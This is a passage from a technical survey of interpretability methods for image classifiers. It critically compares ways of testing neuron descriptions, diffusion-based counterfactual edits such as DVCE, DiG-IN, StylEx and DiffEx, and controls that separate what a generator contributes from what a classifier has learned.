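These measures would probably miss many wrong reports. The similarity score compares embeddings of two texts written by the same language model, with the same instructions and the same class name. The texts would resemble each other even if their claims about the bias differed, since swapping "men" and "women" in a report would change few of its words. To interpret 0.90, we would need the similarity between reports that ought to differ, such as DEXTER's report on the biased classifier and the one from the balanced photographs. The published table has no such comparison. Even a report that matches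 the training photographs could be wrong about the classifier, because a classifier may ignore an imbalance in its data.

The human ratings have a different weakness. In each question, the researchers told the workers how they had trained the classifier and asked whether the description correctly identified the presence or absence of gender bias. Workers could mark down a report that missed the imbalance, but they could not check the claim about skin tone. GPT-4 received the same information. Since the study included no deliberately false reports, nobody knows how low such a report would have scored. Hiding the training details and asking people to match each report to its classifier would have been a harder test.

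### Turning a description back into images

If a description is accurate, images that fit it should excite the detector. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet classes by extracting up to five visual phrases from each report and adding them to the prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name. With the phrases added, the classifier assigned an average of 81.06 out of 100 images per class to the correct class, up from 64.73. The number rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 for seven and fell for three. It fell most for "rifle", from 85 to 68, where the phrases included "individuals in dark clothing".

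This test is more informative than the ratings because it can fail. But some added phrases merely help Stable Diffusion draw the object. For "miniskirt", adding "women wearing miniskirts" raised the number from 19 to 100. Adding plausible phrases from a language model that was not given the report would show how much of the gain depends on the report's content.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed the same idea into a general test for descriptions of neurons. A generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draws images from the description. The program records the neuron's activation on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and calculates two scores:

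- AUC, which Görgün and colleagues also used, is here the chance that a generated image beats a control photograph. A useless description scores about 0.5.
- MAD is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Suppose the control photographs give activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two generated images give 2.5 and 4. The first generated image's activation is higher than those of three of the four photographs, and the second's is higher than all four, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The generated images average 3.25 and the photographs average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.29 among the photographs, so the MAD is (3.25 − 1.5)/1.29, or 1.36.

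Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on class outputs, whose correct descriptions are known. Across four classifiers, true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones had 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three programs that describe inner neurons. INVERT, which chooses from a dataset's labels, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match words to the neuron's activations, mostly did well. MILAN, a trained captioning model, stayed near chance, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65.

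MILAN's descriptions included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the generator could not illustrate it. This ambiguity matters most for early layers, whose neurons often respond to simple patterns that are hard to name.

A high score can mislead too, because a description may be correct but far too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally to every kind of boat, and boats appear in 1% of the control photographs. If the description is "canoe", nearly every generated canoe will activate the neuron more than the 99% of photographs without boats, and the AUC will be at least 0.99. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two checks, which test whether a score falls when the concept becomes too narrow and when it becomes too generic. *LINE* (Zaigrajew,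 Piechota and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither AUC nor MAD passes both.

### Letting a program propose and test descriptions

LINE, Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, uses this kind of test to search for a description. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the names and their scores to generate a new candidate. Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation becomes the candidate's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates a broader concept that covers the three best candidates. LINE tests this concept in the same way and returns the description with the highest score. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

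Unlike DEXTER, LINE needs no gradients, so it can use any image generator. In the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, LINE's images activated neurons more strongly than DEXTER's on average, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. The researchers suggest that DiffExplainer's unreadable embeddings can exploit visual artefacts that words cannot express.

LINE also scored best on CoSy, but that comparison favours it, because LINE searches for descriptions whose generated pictures excite the neuron, and CoSy gives such descriptions high scores using the same generator. When the researchers switched LINE to another generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also ran a test without generated images. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to rate how well each photograph fitted the description, then correlated these ratings with the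 neuron's activations. The table shows the average for each test over six models.

| Method | CoSy AUC | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the top images, had a software bug on two of the models. LINE still has the highest correlations on photographs, but all the correlations are close to zero. This may be partly because most photographs don't contain the concept and SigLIP's ratings are imprecise. Even so, a description can have a nearly perfect AUC and predict very little about how the neuron's activation varies across ordinary photographs.

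The starting names also limit the search. For one feature that responded to graduation clothing, none of the ImageNet names was close enough, and LINE never found the concept. If a neuron has several meanings, the search may cover only one of them. MAIA (2024) and OpenMAIA (2025) are more elaborate systems that can run a wider range of experiments. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe them as agents in which a language model that also accepts images can select dataset examples, generate new images and edit existing ones. They consider these systems harder to interpret than LINE, which records every candidate and its score.

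### What a guarantee can cover

Any such test uses a limited number of images, so the best-scoring description may owe its place to luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large this error can be. They assume that the program chooses from a finite list of concepts and tests them on n images drawn at random from the population of interest. If it measures accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept are both present or both absent, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured accuracy lies within

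r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where |C| is the number of concepts. The chosen concept can then be at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen concept's accuracy is within about 0.05 of the best.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare concepts. For AUC, the formula replaces n with n · ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. If that share is one in a thousand, r rises to 0.73, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Accuracy keeps its tight bound but hardly distinguishes rare concepts. In one simulation, the neuron is active on 5% of images, and the concept appears in 0.1% of images and nearly always activates the neuron. As an explanation of the neuron, this concept has an accuracy of 95.08%, while a concept that never appears would score 95%, and the bound cannot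 separate the two.

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a description depends on the particular images used. They resample the original collection 100 times, allowing repeats, and find the best concept for each sample. They report the most frequent concepts that together account for at least 95 of the 100 results. On neurons of ResNet-50, Network Dissection, which compares activations with hand-drawn outlines of objects, gave more stable results than CLIP-Dissect. Some of CLIP-Dissect's labels were abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

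The researchers prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The bound holds only if the right concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin. A neuron that responds about equally to burritos and dogs would violate the second condition.

Both guarantees concern how closely a concept tracks the neuron's activation, which may not reveal what causes it. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents cloudy areas in the lung but responds to markings that particular hospitals put on their X-rays. If nearly all the X-rays with cloudy lungs carry those markings, both descriptions will track the neuron almost equally well. Adding more X-rays from the same hospitals won't distinguish the two descriptions, but removing the markings from an X-ray and measuring the neuron's activation again would.

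## How are real images edited to test what a class or neuron depends on?

Someone who removes a hospital's markings from an X-ray already suspects that the classifier relies on them. Visual counterfactual explanations are useful without such a suspicion, because a program searches for the change to make. It starts from a photograph and looks for a slightly different version that the classifier assigns to another class. Given a photograph of a horse, it might add stripes, so that the classifier labels the animal a zebra.

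### Three demands on the edited image

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, require three things of such an image:

- Validity: the classifier gives the target class a high probability.
- Realism: the image looks like a natural photograph.
- Closeness: it differs from the original only as much as the change of class requires.

A photograph of some other zebra is valid and realistic, but it differs from the horse photograph in so many ways that viewers can't tell which difference mattered. An adversarial example is valid and close to the original, but viewers can't learn anything from its changes. As with feature accentuation, a search that starts from a photograph tends to end in an adversarial example, so realism is the hardest requirement to enforce.

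Some early methods avoided this problem by explaining only adversarially trained classifiers. These methods could not explain the best ordinary classifiers, which are more accurate.

### Borrowing gradients from a second classifier

The 2022 method, DVCE, was designed to work with any ImageNet classifier. It adds noise to the photograph for 100 of the diffusion model's 200 steps and then removes it. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image and calculates two gradients, one that raises the target class's probability and one that reduces the pixel differences from the photograph. It rescales both gradients to length 1 before weighting them, so the same weights work for different photographs and classifiers. The diffusion model was trained without class labels, so everything specific to the target class has to come from a classifier.

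This was not enough for ordinary classifiers. When the researchers edited a ladybug towards "weevil" for a Swin transformer, the probability reached 0.99 with hardly any visible change. They therefore added a second, adversarially trained classifier as a helper. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under study and w that of the helper. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the program follows w. Otherwise it follows

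u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. Since cos 30° is about 0.87, a small step along u still raises the log of the target class's probability at 87% of the fastest possible rate. The other part of u, with a weight of 0.5, comes entirely from the helper. If v looks like noise, the visible changes may therefore show what the helper has learned.

A later test supports this concern. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied the method to a classifier with random weights, whose gradients are meaningless, and found that the helper still supplied meaningful editing directions. If the method can produce a convincing edit for a random network, then a convincing edit isn't good evidence of what a trained network depends on.

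The three demands also conflict when no helper is needed. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, DVCE's images had a lower (better) FID than those from a direct search over pixels (17.6 against 25.6), and the two methods reached similar average confidence in the target class (93% and 95%). But DVCE changed the pixels about two and a half times as much.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) replaces the helper with a diffusion model already trained with class labels or text, and uses that model to filter the classifier's gradient. It also reports that a gradient search in the compressed latent space, without a diffusion model, produced only imperceptible changes, so compression alone evidently doesn't keep the search from finding adversarial examples.

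### How DiG-IN changes one class into another

DiG-IN, whose search over the inputs of Stable Diffusion we met when generating images for neurons, needs neither a helper nor new training. To edit a photograph, Augustin and colleagues use six steps:

1. A captioning model, OpenFlamingo, describes the photograph, including its background, for example "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. The program looks for starting noise from which Stable Diffusion recreates the photograph. Running the denoising formula backwards gives a first estimate, which is often inaccurate, so the program also adjusts the encoded empty prompt at every step until the result matches.
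3. It replaces the class name in the caption, so that "dog" becomes "cat".
4. It generates an image from the new caption while reusing the original attention maps for part of the process.
5. It uses the same maps to find the object and make a mask.
6. It adjusts the starting noise and the encoded prompts to raise the classifier's confidence in the new class while keeping the background close to the original.

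An attention map records how strongly each word of the caption influences each position in the image. Changing one word normally alters the whole scene, because the new word affects every position. When "cat" replaces "dog" in the caption, reusing the maps from the dog image makes "cat" act mainly where "dog" did, which preserves most of the layout.

For the mask, the program averages the maps for the class name over the first half of the denoising process. These maps are coarse, so it picks five points where the average is high and gives them to a segmentation model, which draws the outline of the object. The mask S is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The final search maximises

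log p(y | x) − w₁ · ‖(1 − S₁) ⊙ (z_0 − E(x₀))‖² − w₂ · ‖(1 − S₂) ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

x₀ is the photograph, x the edited image, z_0 its latent and y the target class. E is the encoder that compresses a photograph into a latent, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. S₁ and S₂ are the same mask at the sizes of the latent and the image, and w₁ and w₂ set how heavily changes to each are penalised. 1 − S is about 0 on the dog, so its fur can change colour with almost no penalty. It is 1 on the beach, so every change there is penalised in full.

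An ordinary distance over the whole image would not work as well, because the right amount of change depends on the object's size. Turning a dog into a cat requires changing far more pixels if the dog fills the photograph than if it is far away. A limit that suits the distant dog would prevent the edit to the large one, and a looser limit would let the search change the beach in the background too.

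The final search is needed because replacing the name alone often leaves the classifier with low confidence in the new class. For a Walker hound changed into a redbone, another breed, this confidence was 0.00 after the replacement and 0.99 after the search. For a cabbage changed into a cauliflower, it rose from 0.02 to 0.99.

However, the new caption also makes Stable Diffusion add the features it learned for cauliflowers before the classifier has any influence. DVCE avoided this by using a diffusion model without class labels. Repeating the edit with different classifiers is a useful check, since features that appear with all of them may come from the generator. Augustin and colleagues did this with four classifiers and found that the choice of classifier could strongly affect the image.

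The method also works on misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target. The CLIP model tested mislabels 14% of ImageNet's "viaduct" validation images as "steel arch bridge". The edits that corrected these errors suggested that CLIP distinguishes the two classes by the shape of the arch.

Some edits fail. Stable Diffusion does not associate the word "Clumber" with a dog breed, so changing a dog's breed to "Clumber" produced an image of a person. In other cases, the new name changed the whole scene, and 20 rounds of optimisation could not restore the original.

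### Where the edit may happen

DiG-IN's mask penalizes changes to the background, so the search will rarely change a crab's class by removing the sand, even if the classifier depends on the sand. The edit can show which changes to the animal are enough to change the class, but it gives little evidence of whether the classifier depends on the surroundings.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) is stricter and allows changes only inside a region chosen in advance. If the predicted class changes, something in that region must be responsible. One can then test, for example, whether editing only the background is enough to change the class. *MaskDiME* (2026) lets the mask adapt during denoising, on the grounds that fixed masks fit poorly when the relevant area shifts during the edit, as when a facial expression changes. *CLEAR* (2026) also confines its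 edits to regions relevant to the target class.

A classifier needs a clean image. According to *FiRe* (2026), earlier diffusion methods obtained one either by slow, repeated denoising or from a poorer one-step estimate. To save time, FiRe uses a model that predicts the clean image directly. *Back to the Feature* (2025) extends counterfactuals to video, where the edit may have to alter a movement. In one example, it changed a classifier's label for a clip from "Down" to "Left". Methods that edit only the late denoising steps are unsuited to this because those steps can't change motion or large structures.

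### Driving one neuron up and down

To test a neuron instead of a class, DiG-IN starts from the same reconstruction of the photograph but reverses the mask. Changes to the object are now costly and changes to the background are nearly free:

maximise φ_n(x) − w₁ · ‖S₁ ⊙ (z_0 − E(x₀))‖² − w₂ · ‖S₂ ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

φ_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. A second search lowers the activation under the same penalties. The result is a pair of neuron counterfactuals, with the same object in two different surroundings. For one neuron that people had linked to the background of "fiddler crab" photographs, the first search added sand and the second removed it.

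A maximised image alone would be weaker evidence than a maximised and minimised pair. As with the school bus problem in feature accentuation, the search might add sand to a photograph whose original activation had nothing to do with sand. This possibility becomes much less likely if removing the sand already in the photograph lowers the activation. The pair also helps to rule out side effects of the generator. If the crab's legs look smoother in both images than in the photograph, smoothing can't explain why the activation rose in one and fell in the other.

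Removing the sand may also darken the picture, so the neuron could be responding to brightness rather than sand. The search can also lower the activation by adding something that inhibits the neuron, without removing what excites it. Replacing the sand with pale pebbles and then with dark sand would help separate these possibilities. If the activation is already zero in the photograph, only the search that raises it can reveal anything.

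Augustin and colleagues also used a saliency method, which divides a neuron's activation among the pixels, to measure which parts of the edited images activated eight neurons of a ResNet50. For the four neurons that people had labelled spurious, 77% to 86% of the activation came from outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four labelled as responding to the object itself. The difference agrees with the labels, but the researchers note that the reversed mask pushes the search to put whatever excites the neuron into the background, which inflates the figures for both groups.

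### From single edits to a ranking

A counterfactual explains one decision. To find out what a classifier depends on in general, we can change one attribute in the same way across many photographs and average the resulting changes in the class's logit. Repeating this for other attributes lets us rank them by their average effect.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how three edits might change a classifier's logit for "older" in four portraits.

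| Edit | A | B | C | D | Mean change | Mean size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Make hair grey | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add a smile | +1.6 | −1.4 | +1.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Glasses matter most when judged by the mean change, and a smile doesn't matter at all. The smile comes first when judged by the mean size of the change, which ignores the signs. Smiling may add wrinkles to some faces and make others look livelier, and these effects cancel in the mean change. The mean size doesn't show whether an attribute makes people look older or younger. Reporting both numbers, along with the share of photographs in which the logit rose, would avoid both problems.

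The average effect of an edit also depends on which photographs are used. If half the people already wear glasses, adding glasses changes nothing for them, and the average effect is about half as large.

### StylEx: a generator trained around the classifier

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), automated this kind of ranking. It uses StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of style numbers, many of which each affect one visible property. An ordinary generator may not reproduce the details a classifier uses, so StylEx trains a new generator for each classifier. The generator receives the classifier's output along with the encoded photograph, and training penalises any reconstruction that the classifier scores differently from the original.

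The program then takes images that the classifier does not assign to the target class. It moves each style number up and down in every image and averages the change in the target logit for each direction. If the average change is positive in both directions, the program discards the number as inconsistent. From the remaining numbers, it chooses the number and direction with the largest average increase. It then sets aside the images in which this change had a large effect and repeats the process on the rest.

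Because images are set aside once an attribute explains them, an attribute can rank low and still matter to the classifier. For example, if glasses and grey hair both affect the classifier's output on the same portraits and glasses are selected first, grey hair may rank low even if the classifier relies on it almost as much.

The researchers tested the attributes by changing up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counting how often the class changed. The last column shows the results with a generator trained without the classifier.

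| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that 40 attributes had to be edited to change the predicted class in 94% of images.

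The global ranking can't replace looking at individual images. For one portrait given to the age classifier, the five attributes with the largest effects differed from those with the largest average effects.

### DiffEx: edits from a list of words

StylEx needs a generator trained for every classifier, and a person has to work out what each style number does. DiffEx, introduced in *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), avoids both. A vision-language model generates a hierarchical list of attributes from a few example images, such as facial hair, then beard, then particular styles of beard. An editing tool based on Stable Diffusion XL then applies these attributes to photographs.

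Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a beam search. It scores the broad groups by the classifier's average output on the edited images and keeps only the best few above a threshold. It then adds more specific attributes to these and keeps a combination only if it scores higher than the one it came from.

Adding a collar raised a cat-versus-dog classifier's score for "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. In one portrait, changing the lip colour or adding a hairband alone had little effect on an age classifier's output, but doing both made it rate the person as much younger. A list of single attributes would miss such combined effects, and the beam search can miss them too if each attribute alone scores too low to be kept through the early rounds.

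The paper describes an attribute's influence as the mean size of the logit change, but the search ranks attributes by the classifier's average output. Since the original photographs are the same for every attribute, this gives the same order as ranking by the mean signed change. In the invented example, the smile would come first by one rule and last by the other.

Kazimi and colleagues list ten DiffEx attributes for each of six kinds of image, compared with three to eight for StylEx. The longer lists are weak evidence that DiffEx finds more of what a classifier uses. The StylEx attributes appear to come from the earlier paper, which used classifiers with a different architecture, and this may explain the difference. A vision-language model can also propose any number of plausible attributes, so a long list is informative only if each edit has a clear effect on the classifier. Counting how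 often each method's top edits change the predicted class, as the StylEx researchers did for theirs, would allow a fairer comparison.

### One direction for a whole dataset

The same edit can change a classifier's decision on nearly every image without corresponding to a single attribute. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) use a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code for its content (typically 512 numbers) and a separate noise pattern for fine detail. They take one photograph, shift its code in many random ways, and record how the classifier's output and the appearance of the decoded image change. A small network learns to predict both changes from the code, and its gradient gives a direction that should change the class with little visible change to the image. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works without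 access to the classifier's weights.

The program then moves the codes of other images along the same direction, choosing the distance separately for each image. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits, this changed the decision about age for 96.0% of images and the decision about smiling for 97.5%. On chest X-rays, it changed the decision for 75% to 91% of images, depending on which of five findings was tested. Directions computed from five different source portraits worked about equally well for age, changing the decision for 96.4% of images on average.

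Yet the visible changes varied. The same age direction changed one woman's skin and mouth, but mainly the upper lip of two men. Directions from different source portraits also changed the same face in different ways. The high success rates show that the autoencoder's codes contain directions that reliably change the classifier's decision, but not that the classifier depends on a single property that can be named.

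*DifCluE* (2025) addresses variety within a class more directly by grouping the codes of a diffusion autoencoder into clusters and finding a separate direction for each cluster. In the invented smile example, it might put portraits A and C in one cluster and B and D in another.

### When one edit changes two things

All these rankings rely on the assumption that an edit changes only the intended attribute. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that their editing tool can also change other attributes and so distort the classifier's scores. Participants in their survey rated the edits about 3.2 out of 5 for isolating the intended attribute.

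Sobieski and Biecek try to identify which changes affected the classifier's output by generating a series of images between the original and the edit. For each pixel, they divide the change in the output at every step by the change in that pixel, average the results, and multiply by the pixel's total change. In an example for smiling, the map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost no weight to altered pixels in a hair clip. But if every pixel changed in equal steps, the formula would give all the altered pixels the same value, so it can separate the teeth from the hair clip only when they change at different points in the series.

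Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let a user switch named concepts on or off during image generation. They report that their edits change the predicted class at least as often as earlier methods do and stay closer to the original images. Their method respects correlations between features, which helps realism but can make the cause harder to isolate. If grey hair usually comes with wrinkles, an edit that adds both shows how the classifier responds to a plausible older face. To find out how much the hair contributed, one would have to restore its original colour, keep the wrinkles, and run the classifier again.

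## How much of the picture comes from the generator?

A generator will tend to draw grey hair and wrinkles together if they occur together in its training photographs, even when the classifier responds to only one of them. Researchers disagree about whether realistic pictures are worth this drawback.

### The argument over a second model

*Feature Accentuation* avoids auxiliary generators so that everything in the explanation is "exclusively attributable to the scrutinized model". The random crops and the wave representation also affect the image, but they contain no information about objects. If whiskers appear, they must come from the classifier or the seed photograph, and anyone can check the photograph. A diffusion model has learned what cats look like from its own training images, so it can draw whiskers whether or not the classifier responds to them. Viewers can't tell the difference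 by looking, and they have little reason to question a detail that fits the scene.

Augustin and colleagues want to know what a classifier responds to among natural images, a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels. They argue that searching over pixels leads to adversarial examples, which reveal little about how the classifier handles photographs. Searching with a diffusion model should help, because earlier research showed that diffusion models remove many adversarial patterns from images. It can also find failures on images of things that nobody has photographed or thought to describe.

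Most searches without a generator still make assumptions about images. Nguyen and colleagues write many earlier methods as versions of one step:

change in x = ε₁ · ∂ log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂ log p(c | x)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probability the method assigns to image x before using the classifier, and p(c | x) is the classifier's probability that x belongs to class c. Penalising large pixel values amounts to assuming a bell-shaped p(x), which pulls every pixel slightly towards zero. A generator provides a far more detailed p(x).

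An invented example shows how the generator can change what the picture shows. Suppose a detector's response is 8 for skis on grass and 6 for skis on snow, but the generator makes snow 100 times as probable. If the program adds the response to the log of the probability, snow gets an extra ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and scores 2.6 higher than grass, so the picture shows snow although the detector responds more to grass. If the program triples the weight of the response, grass scores higher by 6 − 4.6 = 1.4, so the picture shows grass.

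Neither side's argument holds in general. Accentuation makes readable changes to images for ordinary classifiers without a generator, so a search can avoid adversarial noise without one. A generator also doesn't always prevent such noise. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tested a diffusion method on seven classifiers, including one built on SimCLR, which learns features from unlabelled images. The SimCLR classifier did steer the generator, but the resulting images were adversarial examples that did not show the target class.

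### How the generator changes the answer

Generators learn whole objects and scenes. If a neuron responds to pointed ears, a search through a generator is unlikely to produce the ears without a cat's face around them. The face may add nothing to the activation, but a viewer will probably conclude that the neuron detects cats. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, compares images from seven methods with different priors. Images made with hand-designed priors suggested that the network had learned local features, and the survey raises the question of whether it had learned global structure at all. The images made with a generator had the most realistic global structure, but the generator had learned such structure from photographs, so these images can't show whether the network had learned it too.

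The generator does not always complete the object. Some of the early generated pictures showed dog fur without a dog. Augustin and colleagues edited a picture of a fireboat to increase the activation of a feature linked to great white sharks. The water changed and the classifier predicted "great white shark", but no shark appeared. Unwanted objects can also appear without a generator, as when accentuation added parts of a school bus to an iguana.

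Nguyen and colleagues argued that their generator had limited influence because it did not always produce beautiful images, and they published 120 randomly chosen pictures as evidence. The uneven quality shows that the generator could not make a good picture for every neuron, but not which parts of the good pictures came from the generator.

The search also can't find images that the generator is unable to produce. The StylEx comparison included an extreme case, in which one generator produced only healthy retinas. Augustin and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their tests, but it would be hard to notice because the search returns a picture either way.

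The result also depends on the starting prompt, because the search only finds a nearby maximum. In one test, Augustin and colleagues edited the same photograph of a polar bear towards "brown bear" and "American black bear". Changing the name in the caption altered the scene considerably in both cases. The search then restored the original layout for the brown bear but not for the black bear.

### What a class name scores on its own

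Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's optimised words with prompts that took less searching or none. They used 30 ImageNet classes. People had labelled all five leading features as spurious for 15 of these classes, and as core for the other 15. The score is again the number of generated pictures, out of 100, that the classifier (here an adversarially trained ResNet50) assigned to the target class. The figures after ± are standard deviations across classes.

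| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 ± 38.86 | 86.40 ± 23.83 | 64.73 |
| ChatGPT's description | 41.20 ± 40.78 | 78.53 ± 34.02 | 59.87 |
| DiffExplainer captions | 33.20 ± 41.07 | 47.66 ± 44.80 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER's optimised words | 63.00 ± 31.20 | 87.86 ± 15.14 | 75.43 |

The classifier recognises nearly two-thirds of the pictures generated from the class name alone, without any information from its activations or gradients. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a picture shows anything specific to this classifier.

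For core classes, the optimised words score only 1.46 points higher than the name. There was little room for improvement because eight of the 15 names already scored 100.

The gain for spurious classes is about 20 points. The classifier may depend on surroundings that the class name doesn't mention but the search adds to the prompt, or Stable Diffusion may draw the wrong thing when given only the name. For example, "A picture of a puck" scored 0, and adding "ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations" raised the score to 79. The classifier may rely on hockey scenes, or Stable Diffusion may draw a hockey puck only when the prompt mentions hockey. Counting how many of the first 100 pictures contained a puck would help decide between these explanations.

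The gain is also uncertain because scores vary widely between classes. If the two prompts had been tested on different sets of 15 classes, the standard error of the gain would be about 13 points. They were tested on the same classes, so a class-by-class comparison would be more precise. A separate test allows that comparison for eight randomly chosen classes, for which the researchers generated 100 pictures from DEXTER's final prompt three times.

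| Class | Type | Name only | DEXTER's words, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | Spurious | 19 | 96.7 |
| Ski | Spurious | 56 | 79.0 |
| Patio | Spurious | 100 | 100 |
| Volleyball | Spurious | 66 | 55.3 |
| Library | Core | 76 | 95.7 |
| Cowboy boot | Core | 83 | 86.7 |
| Lion | Core | 100 | 100 |
| Cello | Core | 100 | 95.7 |

The four spurious classes gain 22 points on average, but only 4 if the miniskirt class is excluded. The optimised words clearly help with some classes, but an average gain of 20 points doesn't describe a typical class.

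Comparing DEXTER with the class name is unfair in one respect, because DEXTER's search does not receive that name. With 1,000 classes, random words would rarely produce a picture of the right one, so most of DEXTER's 75 points come from information the search obtained from the classifier. A comparison with random words would show how much the search learned in total, rather than only what it learned beyond the class name.

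Still, little of this information can reach the picture. The prompt has six blanks, each filled from a vocabulary of 30,522 entries, so the words carry at most 6 × log₂ 30,522 ≈ 89 bits, about as much as 11 characters of plain text. Stable Diffusion and the random starting noise determine everything else, including the pose, the lighting and any object not mentioned in the prompt. DiG-IN can pass on more detail because its search is not limited to words.

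Unlike DiffExplainer, DEXTER restricts its search to real words, which can also change what a neuron seems to detect. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 online workers to compare pictures from both methods with the highlighted regions of real photographs. The workers more often saw similar objects or settings in DEXTER's pictures, and similar shapes, colours or textures in DiffExplainer's. A neuron that responds to a texture may therefore look like an object detector when DEXTER is used to explain it.

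### Misleading starting words

Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether DEXTER's results reflect the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion by giving the search a wrong word to remember at the start, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was 76.8 with the wrong word and 75.4 with an ordinary start. The corresponding scores were 65.3 and 63.0 for spurious classes, and 88.4 and 87.6 for core classes.

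The search evidently recovers from a bad starting word. However, in DEXTER's standard procedure, the first word that BERT tries immediately replaces the starting word, because no earlier word has a score to beat. The researchers don't say whether they changed this rule for the test. If they didn't, the misleading word had very little time to affect the search.

BERT and Stable Diffusion also have the same biases in both conditions of the test. If Stable Diffusion nearly always draws skis on snow, it does so whichever word the search starts from. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar explanations. For "patio", the ordinary search ended at "patio", while the published path from the misleading start went through "restaurant", "school", "house" and "pool" and ended at "residence".

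### Higher activation and less realistic pictures

Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN's neuron counterfactuals with the "feature attack", which Salient ImageNet had used to help label neurons as core or spurious. Like DiG-IN, the attack changes a photograph to maximise a neuron's activation, but it does not use a diffusion model. It reached higher activations than DiG-IN, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns and it tended to lower the classifier's confidence in the class associated with the neuron. DiG-IN added sand to a photograph of a fiddler crab and dry grass to one of a prairie chicken, and confidence in these classes changed greatly with the neuron's activation.

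DiG-IN's pictures are much easier to interpret than the attack's. But the attack produced higher activations, so the neuron responds even more strongly to some images that DiG-IN did not find. Those images are of little use for predicting the neuron's response to crab photographs, but they may help explain how an attacker could manipulate the classifier.

When Stable Diffusion adds sand, it may also change the light or make the ground look wet, and other neurons may respond to these changes and affect the model's confidence. The neurons in this test belong to the last layer before the logits, so we can calculate exactly how much each one contributes to a change in a logit. For example, if the sand neuron has a weight of 0.3 for "fiddler crab" and its activation rises by 4, it adds 1.2 to the logit. If the logit rises by 5 in total, the other 3.8 comes from other neurons.

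People's preference for realistic pictures doesn't show how much of a picture comes from the generator either. In another test, 30 volunteers compared DiG-IN's class edits with those of DVCE, an earlier method by the same researchers. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's edits and 40.4% of DVCE's as realistic, and preferred DiG-IN's in 59.5% of comparisons. The volunteers judged whether the edits looked realistic, showed the features of the target class and changed mainly the object. A good image editor could do well on all three without using the classifier.

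### Controls that would separate the two sources

One control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Any recognisable object in the result must then come from something other than what the network has learned. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, DVCE failed this test because of its helper classifier, and the size of the edits did not reveal the failure. The average visual difference from the original photograph was 0.29 to 0.32 for every classifier except an adversarially trained one, for which it was 0.38.

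DiG-IN and DEXTER have no helper classifier, but neither paper reports a test with random weights. If such a test gave no recognisable picture, the search might need different settings. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), which concerns feature inversion, suggests that an earlier attempt to synthesise textures with a random network may have failed because its settings were badly scaled.

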